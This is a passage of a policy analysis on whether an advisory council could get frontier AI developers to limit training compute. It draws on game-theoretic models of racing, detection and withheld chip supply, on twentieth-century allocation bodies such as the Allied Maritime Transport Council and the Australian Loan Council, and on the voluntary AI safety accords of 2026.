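Developers' incentives in a single round can also differ from their incentives over the whole race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), developing unsafely earns a player more in every round, whatever the other player does. Over the whole race, two players who always develop safely expect 59 points each, and two who never do expect 68, before accounting for the accumulated risk of disaster. If that risk exceeds about 13%, both do better by staying safe throughout, although each could still earn more in any single round by developing unsafely. The paper's finding that falling behind drives unsafe development suggests that a council should worry most about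 developers in Cedar's position.

### A mediator between two developers

Besides announcing a number, a council can suggest an action to each developer. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) analyses what happens when a mediator does this for the players in a game. One of its examples fits two developers deciding whether to hold back or start a large training run. Alder's payoff comes first in each cell.

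| | Birch holds back | Birch trains |
|---|---|---|
| Alder holds back | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Alder trains | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

This game is known as chicken. Each developer would like to train while the other holds back, but both do worst if they train at the same time. Without a mediator, each could choose at random, holding back two-thirds of the time. Holding back is then worth 6 × ⅔ + 2 × ⅓, or about 4.67 on average, and training is worth the same, 7 × ⅔. Neither can gain by changing its odds, so this is an equilibrium, but both train at once one time in nine.

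Now suppose a council picks one of the three other outcomes, each with probability one-third, and tells each developer privately what to do. Each expects (6 + 2 + 7) / 3 = 5. If the council tells Alder to train, Alder knows that Birch is holding back, and it gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. If the council tells Alder to hold back, Birch is equally likely to be holding back or training. Alder then expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from training. The same holds for Birch, so neither gains by disobeying, and they never both train. Aumann's term for such an arrangement is a correlated equilibrium. For every recommended action *a* and every alternative *b*, it must satisfy

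Σ *p*(*a*, *x*) × [*u*(*a*, *x*) − *u*(*b*, *x*)] ≥ 0

where *x* is the recommendation to the rival, *p* is the probability of that pair of recommendations, *u* is the developer's own payoff, and the sum runs over every possible *x*.

The council cannot tell both developers to hold back every time, because each would then gain by training. At most, it can recommend this half the time and each of the two one-sided outcomes a quarter of the time, which gives each developer 5.25. It also cannot publish its advice beforehand, because if Alder learned that Birch was going to hold back, Alder would train even if the council had told it to hold back. With public advice, the developers could take turns training, but each would get only 4.5, less than they get without a mediator. An advisory body would normally want to publish its recommendations to earn trust, and so would have to give up much of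 this benefit.

A mediator of this kind is no help in a prisoner's dilemma because, as Aumann points out, a player always gains by ignoring a suggestion to cooperate.

People tend to follow this kind of advice in the laboratory. *"Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies": Back to the roots* (Forges and Ray, 2024) reviews the experiments. In one game of chicken, subjects followed about 75% of the recommendations that were worth following if the other player did the same, and 53% of those that were not. In another, they followed 75% of private recommendations to take the less aggressive action and 65% of those to take the more aggressive one, although both were equally worth following. These results are mildly encouraging for a council that mostly advises developers to hold back.

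Other experiments are less encouraging. Subjects were less likely to comply when the advice favoured one player more heavily or when they lost less by ignoring it. Fewer than 10% of pairs agreed in advance to be bound by a mediator's random choice, although about 70% of subjects accepted an equivalent lottery when deciding only for themselves. A company has more at stake than these subjects and more time to calculate, so it would probably be more consistent in following advice only when that served its interests.

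### Cheating, detection and withheld supply

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, developers may hold back if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose two developers each follow a strategy called a grim trigger: each holds back until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then races forever. While both hold back, each earns 3 a month. A developer that cheats earns 5 a month until its rival finds out, after which both race and earn 1 a month each.

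Let δ be the weight a developer gives to next month compared with this month. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next month is worth 9 now. If detection takes *k* months, holding back is at least as good as cheating when

3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5(1 − δᵏ) / (1 − δ) + δᵏ / (1 − δ)

The left side is the value of earning 3 a month forever, and the right side is the value of earning 5 a month for *k* months and 1 a month after that. The condition simplifies to δᵏ ≥ 0.5.

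Now add a resource holder that stops supplying chips or cloud capacity to a developer once it learns of the cheating. If this costs the cheater *w* a month, the cheater earns 1 − *w* after detection instead of 1, and the condition becomes

δᵏ ≥ 2 / (4 + *w*)

The table gives the lowest δ at which restraint holds.

| Months before detection | No withheld supply (*w* = 0) | Withheld supply worth 4 a month (*w* = 4) |
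|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

If cheating stays hidden for four months, a developer will hold back only if it cares about next month at least 84% as much as this month. The supplier's threat lowers that to 71%, so less patient developers will hold back too. In this example, the threat has the same effect as halving the detection time. This assumes that the supplier would carry out the threat, which it may have reasons not to do.

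A supplier that acted fast enough could turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If it withheld supply worth more than 2 in the same month that a developer cheated, the developer would earn less than the 3 it gets from restraint. Each developer would then do best to show restraint as long as the others did, and advice could coordinate them on that outcome.

The main obstacle to restraint is the chance that the race will end, rather than ordinary impatience. A company that discounts the future by 10% a year has a monthly δ of about 0.99, but δ also has to include the chance that the race ends and nobody has anything further to gain or lose. With detection after four months, restraint remains worthwhile if that chance is at most about 15% a month. With the supplier's threat, the limit is about 29%.

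Racing forever is also a harsh response to a breach that may turn out to be an accounting error. At δ = 0.95 and a four-month delay, six months of racing followed by a return to restraint would also deter cheating. A council could recommend this penalty in advance so that one dispute would not end the arrangement.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a more realistic version, in which two firms choose how fast to advance and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that ends all their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capabilities and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Starting from the point where both firms are level with safety, the outcome depends on how risky it is to race:

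| Disaster rate from racing | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing, with no permanent pacing |
| From there up to (1 − *g*)α | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not unconditional racing |

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Advice matters most between them, where both firms would be better off pacing but neither can get there by slowing down alone. At a disaster rate of 0.9, for example, a leader that slows down until a racing rival catches up gets 0.3396, relative to its initial profit. If it races from the start, it gets 0.3448. That is only about 1.5% more, but it is enough to keep both firms racing unless something convinces each that the other will slow down too.

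The two economists then suppose that a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model. A firm that races in secret for a time *L* builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). If *g* is ½ and the delay is six months, the lead is worth three months of progress at full speed, and the rival cannot win it back by racing once it finds out. In the middle range of risk, pacing therefore holds only if the delay is short enough. At low risk no delay is short enough, and at high risk pacing can survive any delay. The economists suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting in embedded evaluators, outside inspectors who follow a company's internal research. But racing together remains an equilibrium however short the delay, so the firms would still need a way to settle on pacing.

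### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

Most of these models have only two players, but there are five leading developers as well as Chinese companies, and some may not want to join. If five developers each independently followed a recommendation 75% of the time, all five would comply only 24% of the time. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect reaching their goal to leave them worse off. In some settings of their model, consolidation or ways for firms to commit themselves improve the outcome. A market with few developers may therefore be easier to slow down, but it also leaves fewer companies in control of AI.

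The repeated game also needs an uncertain end. If developers knew that the race would finish in a particular month, they would have nothing to lose by cheating in that month, so they would have no reason to hold back the month before, and so on back to the start. The median forecasts of AI Futures Project's members put the full automation of software engineering between 2027 and 2030, and a developer might treat that as the end of the race. The group suggests that if all the companies trusted the same risk assessments, they could slow down gradually, with each step depending on the others' last one. But it calls this very fragile, because if one company stopped cooperating, all of them could go back to racing.

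It would help if developers decided every month, rather than once a year, whether to keep following the recommendation. Each would then have less to lose from trusting its rivals, because it could respond sooner if one of them broke the limit. Compute accounts or inspectors would have to reveal breaches within that month. *Racing to Ruin* models firms that cannot start again once they stop. It finds that very slow detection makes endless racing self-enforcing, even between firms that would both prefer to stop.

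Faster detection does not always help in that model, because each firm also suspects that its rival may be the type that never stops. Both firms race until disaster when trust is low, while two rational firms almost always stop when it is high. At intermediate levels of trust, either outcome is possible, and better monitoring can at first make things worse. A firm that knows it will soon see its rival stop can wait for proof before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is faster still. A council could reduce this problem by naming a date on which everyone slows down together, so that no firm has to go first.

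### If the winner takes everything

The argument so far assumes that no developer can gain a permanent lead. If the first developer to build superintelligence could dominate the others permanently, it would not need to fear their response to its cheating. Its future profits, which make restraint worthwhile in the repeated game, would no longer depend on keeping the agreement.

To adapt the earlier example, suppose that δ is 0.95, detection takes four months, and a cheater has some chance of gaining a permanent lead worth 10 a month in that time. Without a supplier's threat, restraint breaks down once that chance exceeds about 17%. If a supplier threatens to withhold supply worth 4 a month, the threshold rises to about 43%, assuming that a developer with a permanent lead no longer needs the supplier. The threat helps a good deal, but it cannot deter a developer that is confident of gaining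 a permanent lead before it is detected.

One reply is that a monopoly on advanced AI might not last. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) suggests that several developers could reach advanced AI at nearly the same time, or that rivals could steal the winner's methods or discover them independently. It cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reached frontier-level reasoning with far less training compute than its larger rivals. Since nobody can be sure of winning, even the current leaders should expect an uncoordinated race to leave them worse off. AI Futures Project likewise thinks American companies could not protect their models from theft by a foreign state. It puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and says much of China's progress comes from copying American models and algorithms.

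This reply is weaker if AI systems can rapidly improve themselves, because a lead of a few months might then be decisive. In any case, developers will act on what they believe, so a company that is sure of its lead will not be persuaded by the argument that anyone might lose.

Another reply is that winning the race may not be worth it. The LessWrong post's model already assumes a single, winner-take-all race, so restraint in it does not depend on future rounds. Holding back is still stable if the chance of disaster is above the crossover and each side trusts the other to do the same. A winner-take-all race therefore removes the reason for restraint in a prisoner's dilemma, but not in an assurance game.

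Even a dangerous race may be hard to stop once it is far along. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a leader whose capabilities are already far ahead of safety keeps racing forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost too much profit and expose the leader to disaster in the meantime. If a council waited for clear proof of danger before recommending a limit, the leading developer might no longer have any reason to accept the limit.

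## What earlier advisory allocation bodies achieved

In the twentieth century, governments several times asked a council with little or no legal power to divide something scarce among its members. Two of these councils allocated merchant ships in the world wars, one allocated American aid to Europe, one scarce metals, and one government borrowing in Australia. In the repeated game, members comply if they would lose more later by cheating than they gain now. The five cases give some idea of where those later losses came from in practice.

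### Merchant ships in the First World War

Britain, France and Italy depended on imports by sea. Britain lost an average of 24 ocean-going ships a month in 1916 and 80 a month in the first half of 1917, when German submarines were sinking ships without warning. By the end of 1917 the three countries had 18 million tons of merchant shipping, down from 24.5 million before the war, and were using about 5.5 million of it directly for the war. They and the United States set up the Allied Maritime Transport Council to coordinate the use of their ships.

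*Allied Shipping Control* (1921) is an account of the council by Arthur Salter, who chaired its executive committee while also running ship requisitioning for the British government. He had reason to judge the council favorably, but he is frank about its limits.

Each government kept executive power over its own fleet. The council gave direct orders only to about 500,000 tons of neutral ships that the Allies had chartered, equal to about 3% of the three countries' tonnage. Henderson writes in *International Co-operation in Two World Wars* that the council controlled about nine-tenths of the world's ocean shipping by the end of the war. Both figures can be right if Henderson's includes ships that governments directed themselves, following the council's advice.

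Governments took the council's advice largely because its members and officials held power at home. Most members were the ministers in charge of shipping and supplies, such as Britain's Shipping Controller, who gave the orders in his own ministry after agreeing to a recommendation in the council. The officials who did the daily work in London also had executive posts or direct influence at home. They told each other about national policies before the four cabinets had committed themselves, which made compromise easier. An earlier shipping committee, which Britain, France and Italy formed in January 1917, had no such ministers or officials and achieved little. The same three countries got much better results with the council's different membership, although the shortage had also become worse by then.

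The Allies had considered giving an international board full power over a common fleet. Salter thinks they were right to reject the idea. If decisions had required a unanimous vote, each country would have blocked any that hurt it, and the board would have been no stronger than an advisory one. If a majority could have decided, the system would have broken down as soon as one government thought a decision unjust. This argument is weaker for companies because, unlike sovereign states, they are under a government that can force them to accept a majority decision.

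The number of ships limited total imports. Twenty committees, each responsible for a commodity such as wheat, wool or petroleum, collected national requests and cut them to fit the expected shipping space. If the requests were still too large, the shipping officials cut them again. Sometimes the ministers set general rules. In August 1918 they capped the next year's raw materials at the previous year's recorded consumption, and in October they fixed total imports of food and of munitions. To help the committees judge their own requests, the council told them that every 5,000 tons they gave up would allow 1,000 more American soldiers to reach France.

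The officials had exact figures for ships and usually for imports, but poor ones for stocks, especially those on farms and in private hands. Every department also asked for slightly more than it needed, and the people who allotted the ships gradually learned how far to discount each request.

Compliance was high where it was measured. Italy needed 600,000 tons of coal a month but had imported only about 440,000 a month in 1917, and its reserves had run out by February 1918. Under the council's plan, mines in southern France supplied some of the coal and some British coal crossed France by rail, which saved shipping. Over eight months the Allies dispatched about 99% of the programme, although nearly 2% of that coal was lost at sea. By November, the Allies had also arranged enough ships to carry 95% of Italy's food programme for the last four months of 1918, 98% of France's, and 110% of the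 programme for Britain, which provided the extra ships.

The council could do little about shortages of anything other than ships. France sent coal to Italy on the understanding that Britain would replace it, but British mines could not supply enough, and French ports and railways could not handle all that arrived. France's coal imports fell from about 1.5 million tons a month in 1917 to under 1.4 million.

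Relief for occupied Belgium shows why assigning shares matters. In December 1917 the Allies jointly guaranteed ships to carry food there, but made no country responsible for providing them, and none did. By April 1918 relief was close to collapse. The council then gave its officials the task, and Britain and the United States each agreed to carry half of the extra cargoes. By November, deliveries were within 7% of the planned amount. Developers might similarly neglect a limit on total training compute if nobody assigned each of them a share.

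Britain was the only member with ships to spare for the others, because the United States needed its own for its growing army. According to Salter, the British government could have forced any ally to keep to a reasonable programme by refusing it ships. This was conditional supply, and Britain mostly left the threat unspoken, but everyone knew about it. Salter expected the real test to come in 1919, when both Britain and the United States would have had ships to give and neither could have dictated terms alone. He was convinced that the council would have passed that test, but the war ended first.

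After the armistice of November 1918, the council quickly lost its authority. By its February 1919 meeting, two members had resigned and several others were absent, and in April it dissolved. Salter's explanation is that the common danger had driven the cooperation, and nothing as strong replaced it in peacetime.

### A shipping board that the ships' owners ignored

In January 1942, President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill set up the Combined Shipping Adjustment Board. Its formal design closely resembled that of the 1918 council. The two countries would in principle pool their merchant ships and exchange full information about them, but each would continue to direct its own fleet. The board, which had branches in Washington and London, was meant to coordinate the two countries' plans but could not order ships to sail.

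The US Army and Navy, which controlled most of the shipping, refused to share responsibility for it with the shipping board. The War Shipping Administration, the powerful American agency for merchant ships, also refused. The joint board that assigned munitions ignored the shipping board too. By the spring of 1943 the shipping board was practically inactive, although it formally existed until 1945. The two countries never used it to agree on a total amount of shipping and divide it.

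Both shipping bodies were advisory and worked during a world war. One difference is that in 1918 the people who agreed to a recommendation could carry it out. In London, the British minister responsible for shipping sat on the 1942 board, but nobody on it could commit the American armed services. The 1942 board's failure suggests that an emergency and a promise to share information are not enough to make an advisory body work if the main resource holders stay away.

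### American aid to Europe

The Marshall Plan gave Western Europe $13 billion between 1948 and 1951. According to *The Marshall Plan, 1948-1951*, Congress appropriated the money in annual instalments, and an American agency, the Economic Cooperation Administration (ECA), evaluated each country's requests and decided on them. The recipients therefore controlled none of the money. But the United States wanted them to work out among themselves how to divide it, through a new body, the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC).

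Each government submitted a programme of its needs, and the OEEC's council recommended how to divide the total that Congress had fixed. The first annual programme was 70 pages long. *First Report on United States Aid for Europe*, a newspaper report from October 1948, describes the Belgian prime minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, handing it to the American ambassador responsible for the plan.

The recipients found it hard to agree. Time's *Corrective Lurch* reported that one round of talks in Paris succeeded only after the United States had been asked to step in, which some Europeans resented. It added that failure would have gravely endangered the whole plan. Each country had a reason to accept a smaller share than it wanted, because without an agreement there might have been no aid for anyone.

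The United States could still change the result. About $3,776 million was available to divide for 1949–50, but the ECA insisted on setting aside $150 million of it for purposes it would choose, and proposed to take this from every country in proportion. That would have cut Britain's share by about $38 million, to $920 million. The United States also had a separate agreement with each recipient, as CVCE's *The Marshall Plan and the establishment of the OEEC* notes, so it could deal with any of them without the OEEC.

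Compliance was less of an achievement here than it was with the ships, because a recipient could not take more than the ECA approved. The OEEC's achievement was agreement on the shares. A council with no chips might do the same for compute if the chip owners asked it to divide their capacity and supplied developers accordingly. However, the owners would decide the total and might offer as much capacity as they could sell.

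### Scarce metals during the Korean War

Raw materials became scarce after the Korean War began in 1950, and *International Materials Conference* (1951) says the shortage worsened when Chinese troops entered the fighting. Britain, the United States and France responded by setting up the International Materials Conference in Washington. The British government's *Economic Survey* traces the conference partly to talks between the British prime minister and President Truman.

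The International Materials Conference had a central group of ten members and seven committees for groups of materials, such as copper, lead and zinc. Twenty-seven countries took part, according to *The International Materials Conference*, a report in a New Zealand newspaper. Each committee had about a dozen countries, chosen from the main producers and consumers. The committees could recommend allocations, but the producing countries held the metal, and member governments had to put the plans into effect.

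A committee needed comparable figures before it could recommend shares. Hansard's *International Materials Conference*, from the British parliamentary record, explains that the committee for copper, zinc and lead agreed on a questionnaire about production and requirements in 1951 and 1952. It also wrote to non-members with a significant interest in these metals. The allocation plans were meant to cover everything that member countries had available, and they distinguished between defence, strategic stockpiles and essential civilian use. Committees then recommended a tonnage for each country every quarter. Some shares were very small, and JTA's *International Materials Conference Allocates Copper for Israel* (1952) reports that members accepted a recommendation to give Israel 100 tons of copper.

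By the conference's own account, members carried out most of the allocations as planned. British figures provide a partial check. Hansard's *Raw Materials (UK Allocation)* reports that the conference allocated Britain 91,960 tons of copper for the last quarter of 1951, of which the government expected about 83,900 to be available for use in that quarter. It expected to have its full allocations of sulphur and nickel, and slightly more tungsten than it was allocated. Metal can arrive late, so the 9% gap for copper does not prove that anyone broke the plan, but it shows that an allocation did not guarantee delivery within the quarter.

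Large countries could also bargain outside the conference when each had something the other needed. In talks whose record the US State Department has published, American officials said they could justify sending steel to Britain only if Britain supplied scarce materials such as aluminium, copper and tin in return. They expected political trouble at home if they gave up steel that American factories wanted. The conference had a committee for copper, but none for steel, aluminium or tin.

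The conference wound down as the shortages eased. It was still allocating zinc in the spring of 1952. By November a minister listed only copper, sulphur, tungsten, molybdenum, nickel and cobalt, and said some committees were not continuing, according to Hansard (1952). The conference ended in 1953, after helping countries share scarce materials for two years. Nobody had asked it to limit consumption when supplies were plentiful.

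### Borrowing limits in Australia

The Australian Loan Council is the closest parallel to an aggregate limit on compute, because in its later decades it tried to keep borrowing below what its members could have obtained. It also switched between voluntary, binding and conditional rules while its membership stayed much the same. *Government Borrowing in Australia* (1989), an article in the *Melbourne University Law Review*, covers its history from its beginnings to the late 1980s.

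After the First World War, Australia's federal government (the Commonwealth) and the six states competed for the same lenders. In 1923 they formed a voluntary council to agree on when to borrow and on what terms, though each government still decided how much to borrow. *Agreement of State and Federal Treasurers*, a newspaper report from February 1924, describes one such agreement, a temporary ceiling of 6% interest on loans of up to ten years. The rate on new Commonwealth loans fell from a high of 6.6% in 1921–22 to 5.25% in 1926–27, and contemporaries gave the council some of the credit.

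Coordinating the dates and interest rates of loans could save every government money, but borrowing less would have meant building fewer railways, and the council could do little more than ask for it. In October 1927 it recommended that governments reduce their loan requirements to a minimum, according to the Dominion's *Australian Loans* (1927), which mentions neither a total for borrowing nor each government's share. New South Wales, led by Premier Jack Lang, had left the council in 1925.

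In December 1927 the governments signed a binding agreement, to which voters then gave constitutional force. The council could now fix the total by majority vote. Each state had one vote and the Commonwealth had two, plus a casting vote, so the Commonwealth needed the support of only two states. The Commonwealth took over the states' existing securities in 1929 (Australian Bureau of Statistics, 1964) and from then on did most of the borrowing for all the governments. The agreement included a formula for dividing a reduced total if the members could not agree, but it was so badly designed that it had no practical effect.

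Lang's government soon tested the new legal powers. It stopped paying interest to the Commonwealth in early 1931, stayed away from the council for half a year and returned under severe financial pressure. In January 1932 it defaulted again. The Commonwealth passed a law that let it collect the state's revenues directly, a way of forcing payment that no advisory council could have used. The High Court upheld the law, and when Lang ordered his officials to disobey, the state's governor dismissed him.

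Later the Commonwealth relied more on money than on law. From 1942 it alone collected income tax, and it became able to lend to the states. In 1951, when the markets seemed unable to lend all the states wanted, the Commonwealth agreed to cover any shortfall in their loans, but only after cutting the programme by 25%. It did the same in 1952, although all six states objected. The formal votes now mattered little. The states mostly argued about their shares, which tended to follow past practice. No state's share changed by more than two percentage points between 1952–53 and 1986–87.

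### How the states got around the limit

The binding agreement covered governments but not the public bodies they created, such as electricity authorities. Two lawyers had warned the state of Victoria at the outset that any government could use such bodies to borrow beyond its limit. In 1936 the council tried to close the gap with a Gentlemen's Agreement, which had no legal force. From the 1950s the Commonwealth supported this non-binding limit by making compliance a condition of underwriting the states' loans.

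Under the later rules, large authorities in each state shared a fixed borrowing total. Each small authority had its own ceiling, but after 1962–63 their combined borrowing was unlimited. States therefore created many small authorities, apparently just to use their ceilings. They also borrowed through companies they partly owned, and used leases and deferred payments, which the rules did not count as loans. In 1979–80 about 95% of borrowing by state authorities fell within the council's programmes. By 1984 the share for the previous year was estimated at only a quarter. Some of the drop came from the council's 1982 decision to exempt the domestic borrowing of major electricity authorities, but most of the rest came from avoidance.

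The Commonwealth's leverage had probably weakened too. The loan programme it underwrote shrank in real terms every year between 1975–76 and 1985–86, so the states had less to lose if the Commonwealth withheld it. Private lenders were willing to finance the states' authorities instead. A cloud company that threatened to cut off a developer would also have less leverage once the developer had found enough capacity elsewhere.

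The Commonwealth also avoided the rules. In the mid-1970s, ministers in Gough Whitlam's government obtained authority to borrow up to US$4 billion without asking the council. They said the borrowing was for "temporary purposes", which the binding agreement exempted, although documents suggested that at least one loan would have run for 20 years. The government withdrew the authority before borrowing anything, but the affair contributed to its fall in 1975. An AI developer could stretch an exemption for safety research or customer service in the same way.

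In 1984–85 the council replaced the Gentlemen's Agreement with voluntary "global limits" on all new borrowing by public authorities, including leases and similar devices. The states joined mainly because the council offered their authorities access to foreign bond markets. The limit on state authorities fell from $6.8 billion in 1984–85 to about $3.8 billion in 1989–90, and total borrowing came back under central control. When Queensland refused to accept its limit in 1988, the Commonwealth threatened to cut the tax revenue it passed on to the state. A law then made the states' general grants depend on compliance, so the arrangement was no longer voluntary.

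The council has again worked voluntarily since July 1993, according to the Australian Government's *Australian Loan Council*. Governments tell it how much they plan to borrow, and it considers their finances and the effect on the economy. The Australian Government's *Australian Loan Council arrangements* (2005) says the emphasis is on transparency rather than strict limits, so that financial markets can judge each government. Published compute accounts could play a similar role, but lenders penalise risky borrowers by charging them more, and it is less obvious who would penalise a developer for using too much compute.

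### What compliance depended on

The table treats Australia's main arrangements separately, because compliance varied so much between them.

| Body | Who held the resource | What it could decide | How it set and divided the total | Compliance | Why it ended or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied Maritime Transport Council, 1917–19 | Member governments; Britain had ships to spare | Advice; orders to 3% of tonnage | Ships available; committees cut national requests | High | The war ended |
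| Combined Shipping Adjustment Board, 1942–45 | Mostly the US armed services and shipping agency; British shipping ministry | Advice | No effective total or shares | Main holders ignored it | Inactive by 1943 |
| OEEC, aid from 1948 | US government held all of it | Recommended shares | Congress set the total; recipients negotiated shares | Recipients accepted shares, with US help | Marshall aid ended in 1951 |
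| International Materials Conference, 1951–53 | Producing countries | Recommended shares | Expected supply, divided each quarter | Mostly good, by its own account | Shortages eased |
| Loan Council, 1923–27 | Private lenders | Advice on dates and terms | No total or shares | Good on terms; one state left | Binding agreement |
| Loan Council, government loans from 1927 | Private lenders; increasingly the Commonwealth from 1951 | Binding totals | Majority vote, later Commonwealth offer; past shares | One major default, then high | No state loans left by 1989–90 |
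| Gentlemen's Agreement, 1936–84 | Private lenders; Commonwealth underwrote other state loans | Non-binding limits on authorities | Total for large authorities, divided by past shares; separate ceilings for small ones | 95% covered in 1979–80, a quarter by 1984 | Widespread avoidance |
| Global limits, from 1984 | Private lenders; Commonwealth held tax revenue | Limits, voluntary at first | One total, divided among governments | Good, with threats | Disclosure replaced limits in 1993 |

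Members complied most when those backing the advice controlled something they needed. In 1918 the ministers on the council ran the ships, and one of them had extra ships to lend. In 1942 the main American resource holders stayed outside the board, and it failed. The OEEC controlled nothing, but the United States, which held all the money, wanted its advice. These cases suggest that advice can be effective if a resource holder is willing to act on it, whether that holder is inside or outside the council. Since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, a council on compute might need the cooperation of Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle as well as the developers.

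Whether members had alternatives explains much of the rest. New South Wales could leave the voluntary Loan Council in 1925 because it could still borrow by itself. It came back in 1931, when money was hard to find. The states respected the Gentlemen's Agreement much less once their authorities found other ways to raise money. A developer that can buy chips from another supplier or rent computing capacity abroad is in a similar position.

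Most of these bodies divided scarce goods such as ships or metal, and a member that left could not create more of them. A council that limited training compute would ask developers to leave available chips unused or to use them for something other than training. A developer that left would immediately have more compute for training, unless someone withheld it. The Loan Council had this difficulty in the 1980s, and it eventually needed a threat to the states' tax revenue. The good results of 1918 and 1951 are therefore weaker support for a limit on total training compute than they seem.

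The Transport Council collapsed soon after the shared emergency ended, which shows how much the emergency had helped it. But a shared emergency did not save the shipping board of 1942, and the Loan Council lasted for decades in peacetime with the help of law and money. A serious accident could create a sense of emergency among AI developers, but it might well not last, since even the Allies' solidarity on shipping faded within months of victory.

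Agreed statistics seem necessary for any division that members regard as fair, though they do not make anyone comply. The Transport Council and the Materials Conference both spent much of their effort collecting comparable figures. The shipping board of 1942 was promised full information and still failed. In Australia the main trouble was with definitions, because a lease raised money for a state just as a loan did but was not counted until the global limits included it.

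Advisory bodies also worked better when their members could commit their governments. This was the Transport Council's great strength, and the American members of the 1942 board lacked that authority. The equivalent for compute would be an executive who decides how a company uses its chips, whether on a new council or in an existing group such as the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own safety association. Such authority still doesn't guarantee good faith. The treasurers on the Loan Council had full authority, yet their governments found ways around its limits.

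### Limits of the comparison

Five cases are too few to separate these causes. The Transport Council had ministers, good shipping figures, a desperate emergency and a dominant supplier all at once, so nobody can tell how it would have done with only two of them. The cases may also overrepresent success, because bodies that achieved something are more likely to leave detailed histories than ones that soon gave up. A wider search might turn up more failures. Much of the evidence for success comes from the bodies themselves or from people who ran them. Compliance also means different things across the cases, such as coal delivered to Italy or loans counted in Australia.

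The members of these earlier bodies were governments, and most were not trying to ruin each other. Britain gained when Italy had enough coal to keep fighting, but it is not obvious that OpenAI gains when Anthropic has enough compute to train its next model. Wartime allies could also show each other plans that rival companies would guard closely, which helped the officials of 1918 reach agreement. However, companies are subject to national laws, so a government could turn a recommendation into a requirement much more easily than the Allies could have done with each other.

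Finally, ships, metal and loans were easier to observe than computation is. Ships call at ports, metal crosses borders and lenders keep records of what a state owes them. Inspectors can count chips too, but they cannot see from the outside when those chips switch from serving customers to training. Australia's states avoided a limit on their debt by calling it something else, even though public debt is well documented. Developers could likewise relabel their training runs, and outsiders would have fewer records to catch them with.

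## The voluntary arrangements of 2026 and antitrust law

The earlier councils mostly had a total to share out, such as shipping space, dollars or copper. In 2026, American AI developers made several voluntary safety promises, some at the White House and some on their own, but none sets a total for compute. These promises are the closest that frontier developers have come to accepting common rules on how they train models. A working limit would need a total, a way to divide it, a way to check compliance and a penalty for violations.

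### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Elon Musk for xAI. The six companies include all five leading developers and the main designer of their chips, but not Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, which rent out much of the computing capacity.

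The accord has four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It looks especially at cyber, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
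4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces much of the accord's text. The quoted passages cover all four layers and include a promise that the companies will meet to "establish standards and best practices" and a statement that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. They do not mention compute. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a single testing method, so two companies could both pass their audits under quite different standards.

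Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Other laws do create a small legal risk for companies that lie about complying. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor could face a case for deceiving its customers. Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November, could also face one from its shareholders. But the company would be punished for the lie, and one that trained far more than its rivals would have broken no promise.

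On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies to set dates. CNA (2026) reports that each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce how it would put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. These dates make the accord easier to check, because outsiders can see whether a company has named an auditor, though they can see the auditor's findings only if the company publishes them. The reported commitments again contain nothing about compute.

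According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), the signatories also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed the need for standards for auditing their internal controls. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in 2023, so its members have included both developers and large owners of computing capacity from the start. That makes it the most obvious existing body to advise on compute. It could begin by recommending how auditors should count compute, which would be useful even if the companies never agreed on a limit. So far, the accord has given the forum safety controls to work on but no compute to share out.

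A separate voluntary scheme covers government testing. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a meeting in early August at which officials reviewed the scheme with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Companies may submit advanced models up to 30 days before release, when the training compute has already been used.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei went further than the accord in his September essay, which called for slower progress, though he expected that progress would "still seem fast". The law firm Holland & Knight sets out his three steps in a guide to pacing agreements. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Next, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits. Finally, governments, including undemocratic ones, would try to reach a verified international agreement.

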